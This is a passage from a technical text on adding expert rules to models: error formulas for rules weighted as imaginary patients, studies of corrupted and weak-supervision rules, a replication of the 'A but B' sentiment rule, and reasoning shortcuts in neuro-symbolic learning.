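The bias of this estimate is m(r − p)/(m + n). Its variance is np(1 − p)/(m + n)², because only the real patients differ between samples. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error:

error = (m²(r − p)² + np(1 − p)) / (m + n)²

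Suppose the true risk is 30% and m and n are both 20. The error from the data alone is 0.0105. Adding a rule that puts the risk at 35% lowers the error to 0.0033, about the same as with 65 real patients and no rule. If the rule puts the risk at 70% instead, the error rises to 0.043, about the same as with five real patients and no rule.

The rule breaks even when the combined error equals p(1 − p)/n, the error of the data alone. Multiplying both sides by (m + n)² and rearranging gives

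m²(r − p)² = p(1 − p) × m(m + 2n)/n

and dividing by m² and taking the square root gives

break-even error of the rule = √(p(1 − p)(2/m + 1/n))

For a hard constraint, 2/m disappears and the break-even error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Real patients | Break-even error, rule counted as 20 patients | Break-even error, hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 15 points | 3 points |
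| 2,000 | 15 points | 1 point |

A hard constraint that is five points off therefore helps with fewer than 84 patients and does harm with more. The rule counted as 20 patients stays useful at every sample size in the table if it is less than about 15 points off, because the real patients gradually outweigh it. Even when it is 40 points off, it does less damage as the data grow. It makes the error four times as large with 20 patients, twice as large with 200 and 13% larger with 2,000.

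### Rules with deliberate mistakes

Real rules can contain mistakes other than a misjudged risk. Towell and Shavlik tested several kinds by corrupting the rules that KBANN, their method from the previous section, turns into a neural network. The table shows how each kind affects the untrained network, using the pneumonia rule "if fever and breathless" as an example. It lists the output of the rule's unit for two patients under 65.

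| Version of the rule | Fever and breathless | Fever only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Extra condition: "and over 65" | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Missing condition: "if fever" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Inverted condition: "fever and not breathless" | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The extra condition lowers the outputs for both patients but still ranks the patients correctly, so training only has to loosen the rule. The inverted condition ranks them in the wrong order, and training has to reverse the sign of a large weight.

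The experiments on DNA promoters are consistent with this. Towell and Shavlik corrupted each condition in the biologists' rules with a fixed probability. KBANN still predicted better than an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, but it predicted worse when they inverted 30% of the conditions.

KBANN also kept its lead when the researchers deleted up to 10% of the whole rules, and adding random rules made little difference. Each random rule had about four conditions, and each condition required a specific letter out of four possible ones at some position, so a typical rule applied to only one sequence in 256. A plausible but wrong rule that applied to many sequences could have harmed the predictions more.

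Towell and Shavlik advise including a condition that might be useful but leaving out one that is false. Their evidence comes from one collection of 106 sequences, with four random corruptions for each kind of mistake.

Mistakes in the rules may do more harm when the rules enter as a penalty in the training loss. Srinivas and colleagues mined associations between objects from image collections, such as which objects tend to appear together, and penalised networks for breaking them. These rules came from data and were not supplied, but they still show what imposing rules can do. On a collection with 80 kinds of object, the penalty cut one network's average precision from 72% to 41%, but another's only from 82% to 80%. On a collection with 20 kinds, the first network improved by one point. Such a large drop in only one network suggests that the penalty disrupted its training, so the rules themselves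 may not have been very wrong.

### Training on labels produced by rules

Rules can also produce training labels, an approach called weak supervision. If a company has 10,000 unlabelled product reviews, an expert might write rules such as "a review that contains 'excellent' is positive", use them to label the reviews, and train a network on the results. This removes the shortage of labels, but the example rule mislabels every review that says "far from excellent". Adding more reviews reduces the variance of the network's predictions but doesn't remove this bias.

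*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on labels produced by rules, using eight English text datasets. The trained models beat the rules' own labels only when the researchers also had some examples that people had labelled correctly, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without those examples, the models did about as well as the rules or worse.

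An analyst who has clean examples can also train on them directly. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of using rules then soon disappeared. One of the best weak-supervision methods did better with fewer than five clean examples per class, but on most of the classification tasks, training on the clean examples alone overtook it at 10 to 20 per class. Recognising 18 kinds of name in running text took 400 clean sentences, only 0.3% of the number that the rules had labelled.

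The fairest way to use the rules is to train a model on the labels they produce, then continue training it on the clean examples. With 50 clean examples per class, this improved on training with the clean examples alone by less than 1% on six of the eight collections.

Zhu and colleagues found that clean examples helped most when the rules were wrong on about half of them. Performance fell substantially when the rules were already right on more than 70%. A random sample may therefore be a poor choice. If the rules are right 90% of the time, 50 random examples will include only about five that can correct them.

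Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the earlier tasks were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with training that also uses the rules. They confirmed the earlier finding on six of the older collections, four of which had crossover points below 200. They then tried tasks that had more classes or required more expertise. The crossover point was above 1,000 both for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and for sorting product reviews into 31 categories. On a task about unfair clauses in online terms of service, with rules written by a law student, training that used the rules was still ahead when all 200 clean labels were in use.

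Better rules also raised the crossover point on the ChemProt collection, where the task is to identify how a chemical and a protein in a sentence are related. Zhang and colleagues revised the rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised the rules' accuracy on the sentences they covered from 55% to 63%. The crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600. The table gives the accuracy with the revised rules.

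| Clean labels | With rules | Clean labels only | Advantage of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5% | 50.4% | 12.1 points |
| 200 | 68.5% | 58.5% | 10.0 points |
| 401 | 72.6% | 68.4% | 4.2 points |
| 803 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 0.5 points |
| 1,607 | 82.0% | 81.6% | 0.4 points |

These rules were wrong more than a third of the time, but they never lowered accuracy. The final round of training on clean labels corrected the errors the network had learned from them.

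The two studies' findings differ less than their titles suggest, because one counts labels per class and the other counts them in total. For the bank questions, 1,000 labels is 13 per class, which is close to the earlier finding. ChemProt has ten classes, so its crossover point of 1,600 labels is 160 per class, which does differ from the earlier finding. The crossover points also leave out the 250 labelled examples that people studied before writing the rules for the product reviews and the bank questions.

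The lower crossover points come from tasks whose number of classes is closer to that of a clinical table with two outcomes. But RoBERTa had learned a lot about language before it was trained on any of the labels. A model trained from scratch would need more than 10 clean examples per class, so rules could keep their advantage in larger training sets.

### The "A but B" rule

A rule about the word "but" became a well-known example of logic improving a neural network. Under this rule, a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. For example, "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess" is negative overall.

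Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, added this rule to a network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each possible label a truth value v between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the rule, and corrected the network's probabilities:

corrected probability ∝ original probability × e^(−6(1 − v))

If b is the network's probability that clause B is positive, the truth value is (1 + b)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative". Suppose the network gives the sentence about the acting a 60% chance of being positive but gives its second clause, B, only a 10% chance. The truth values are then 0.55 for "positive" and 0.95 for "negative". The correction multiplies the sentence's positive probability, 0.60, by e^(−2.7) = 0.067 and its negative probability, 0.40, by e^(−0.3) = 0.741. After rescaling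 so that the two sum to 1, the chance that the sentence is positive is 12%.

Hu and colleagues (not the team behind the clinical viewpoint discussed earlier) used this correction in two ways. In distillation, the network learns to imitate the corrected probabilities during training. In projection, the analyst applies the correction to the trained network's predictions. They reported that using both raised accuracy from 87.2% to 89.3%, mostly through distillation.

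In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) ran the published code with 100 different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights among other things.

| Use of the rule | Accuracy reported in 2016 | Average over 100 seeds | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Distillation | 88.8% | 88.0% | 82.2% |
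| Projection | 87.9% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

The average gain from using both was 1.1 points, about half what the original study reported, and nearly all of it came from projection. Random variation between training runs explains the difference. When Krishna and colleagues trained the network on whole sentences only, without the rule, its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on the random seed, a wider range than the reported gain.

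Applying the rule through projection raised accuracy by 9.3 points on the "A but B" sentences it covers. These make up only 11.5% of the test set, so the overall gain could not be much more than one point.

Pretraining made the rule almost redundant. Krishna and colleagues gave the network word representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and trained it on whole sentences. Without the rule, this network scored 86.5% on "A but B" sentences, compared with 83.4% for the older network with projection. Adding projection to the ELMo version did not significantly improve its score.

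The rule also caused some bias. Krishna and colleagues had nine people judge each "A but B" sentence, and then removed the ambiguous ones in steps. The benefit of projection shrank at each step, and on the clearest sentences it lowered average accuracy. So the rule helped most on sentences that people disagreed about. Only 210 test sentences had the "A but B" form, and fewer remained after each step, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

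It is still unclear whether the rule helps more when data is scarce. Hu and colleagues reported a gain of 2.6 points with 5% of the training sentences (about 350) and 2.0 points with 30%. The gain was larger with less data, as expected, but the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. The re-test with 100 seeds used the full training set, so it did not test this.

### Right predictions from wrong concepts

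A model can satisfy every rule and predict every training label correctly while attaching the wrong meanings to the terms in the rules. This can happen when a neural network first extracts concepts from an image, such as digits or traffic lights, and rules then derive the label from those concepts. The training data usually contain only the final labels. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed that a wrong set of concepts can solve the training problem as well as the right one, and they call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Researchers had generally expected the rules to ensure good concepts, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

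Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. The network assigns a value to each image, and the rule is that the label equals the sum of the two values. The training set has two kinds of example, a 4 with a 5 (label 9) and a 3 with a 2 (label 5). One possible shortcut is the following:

| Image | Correct value | Value under the shortcut |
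|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it makes no training errors. For a new pair, a 4 and a 2, it computes 3 + 4 and predicts 7 instead of 6.

There are ten ways to choose two digits that sum to 9 and six ways to choose two that sum to 5. The network can therefore assign values to the four images in 10 × 6 = 60 ways that fit the training labels, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Several of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues review in the August 2026 version of their overview reduce this number:

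| Change to the training | Ways that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A thousand more images of the same two pairs | 60 |
| Require different digits to have different values | 36 |
| Add a second task, the product of each pair | 4 |
| Label one image as a 4 and one as a 2 | 1 |
| Add two new pairs, 5 with 5 (label 10) and 5 with 3 (label 8) | 1 |

The last row works because two 5s can sum to 10 only if the image of a 5 has the value 5, which then fixes the other three values. The number of examples matters less than which combinations they cover. Small datasets tend to cover fewer combinations, which makes such shortcuts more likely.

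Other rules allow shortcuts however much data there is. Suppose a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two makes the right decision every time, but its explanations are wrong because it labels a pedestrian as a red light. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian.

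The simplest remedy is to label some of the concepts directly, but this takes expert time that the rules were supposed to save. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require much labelling is still an open problem. They also describe ways to detect the uncertainty without removing it. For example, an analyst can train several networks that fit the labels equally well and see where their concepts differ. In the digit example, the networks would predict the same sums from different digits.

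Checking rules for shortcuts in advance is hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Finding the smallest change that would remove the shortcuts is also computationally hard. Testing whether any two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because three or more may be exchangeable in a cycle even when no two can be swapped.

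A rule set cannot have this problem when it uses an ordinary clinical table, because a column named "fever" already records fever. The problem would arise in a hospital if a network first extracted findings from scans or doctors' notes and the training data recorded only the final diagnosis.

### Checks on supplied rules

An analyst can test each rule by refitting the model without it on the same cross-validation folds. A rule that applies to eight of 100 patients can directly change at most eight predictions, so removing even a useful rule may have no clear effect. If two rules cover the same patients, dropping either one may change nothing, and the analyst has to drop both to see what they contribute. For a neural network, the analyst should also average the comparison over many random seeds, as the "A but B" case showed.

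A second check compares the rule with held-out patients whom the expert did not consider when writing it. Suppose a rule applies to 20 such patients and six of them are ill. If the rule puts the risk at 70%, it is almost certainly wrong for this hospital, because at that risk six or fewer cases would occur in less than one in a thousand samples. If the rule puts the risk at 50%, many analysts would keep it, because at that risk six or fewer cases would occur about 6% of the time. But if the true risk is 30%, that rule is off by 20 percentage points, more than the break-even error for either a hard constraint or a rule counted as 20 patients.

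In general, a hard constraint breaks even when its error equals the standard error of the observed rate. A rule that is wrong by that amount will pass a conventional significance test about five times out of six. With 20 patients and a true risk of 30%, the rule would have to be off by about 29 percentage points for the test to detect the mistake 80% of the time. A small table can therefore reliably reveal only large errors, and passing the test does not show that a rule is accurate.

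When a rule and the data disagree, the data may be wrong. In the intensive-care study described earlier, the clinicians' ratings conflicted with the records partly because of how the hospital scored patients on breathing tubes. The analyst should show the conflicting cases to the expert, who may find a recording quirk or a missing exception. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) automates part of this work by using a small labelled set to repair rules that produce labels. If a network extracts the concepts, the expert should also check the concepts on a few cases, since the final predictions can be correct even when the network uses a shortcut.

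The analyst should also make sure that a doubtful rule loses influence as data accumulate. A common design prevents this by adding a fixed multiple of the rule's penalty to the average loss per example, which gives the rule the same weight relative to the data at every sample size. In the pneumonia calculation, this is like always setting m equal to n. If the true risk is 30% and the rule puts it at 70%, the rule would then pull the estimate towards 50%, even with a million patients.

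A fixed number of imaginary patients avoids this, and the error formula shows how many to use. The error is lowest when

m = p(1 − p) / (r − p)²

This number does not depend on n. The analyst does not know p, but can ask the physicians how far off their figure might typically be. If they say 10 percentage points and the risk is around 30%, the rule should count as 0.21/0.01 = 21 patients. The rule then makes up about half of the estimate when the hospital has 20 real patients, 10% when it has 200 and 1% when it has 2,000.
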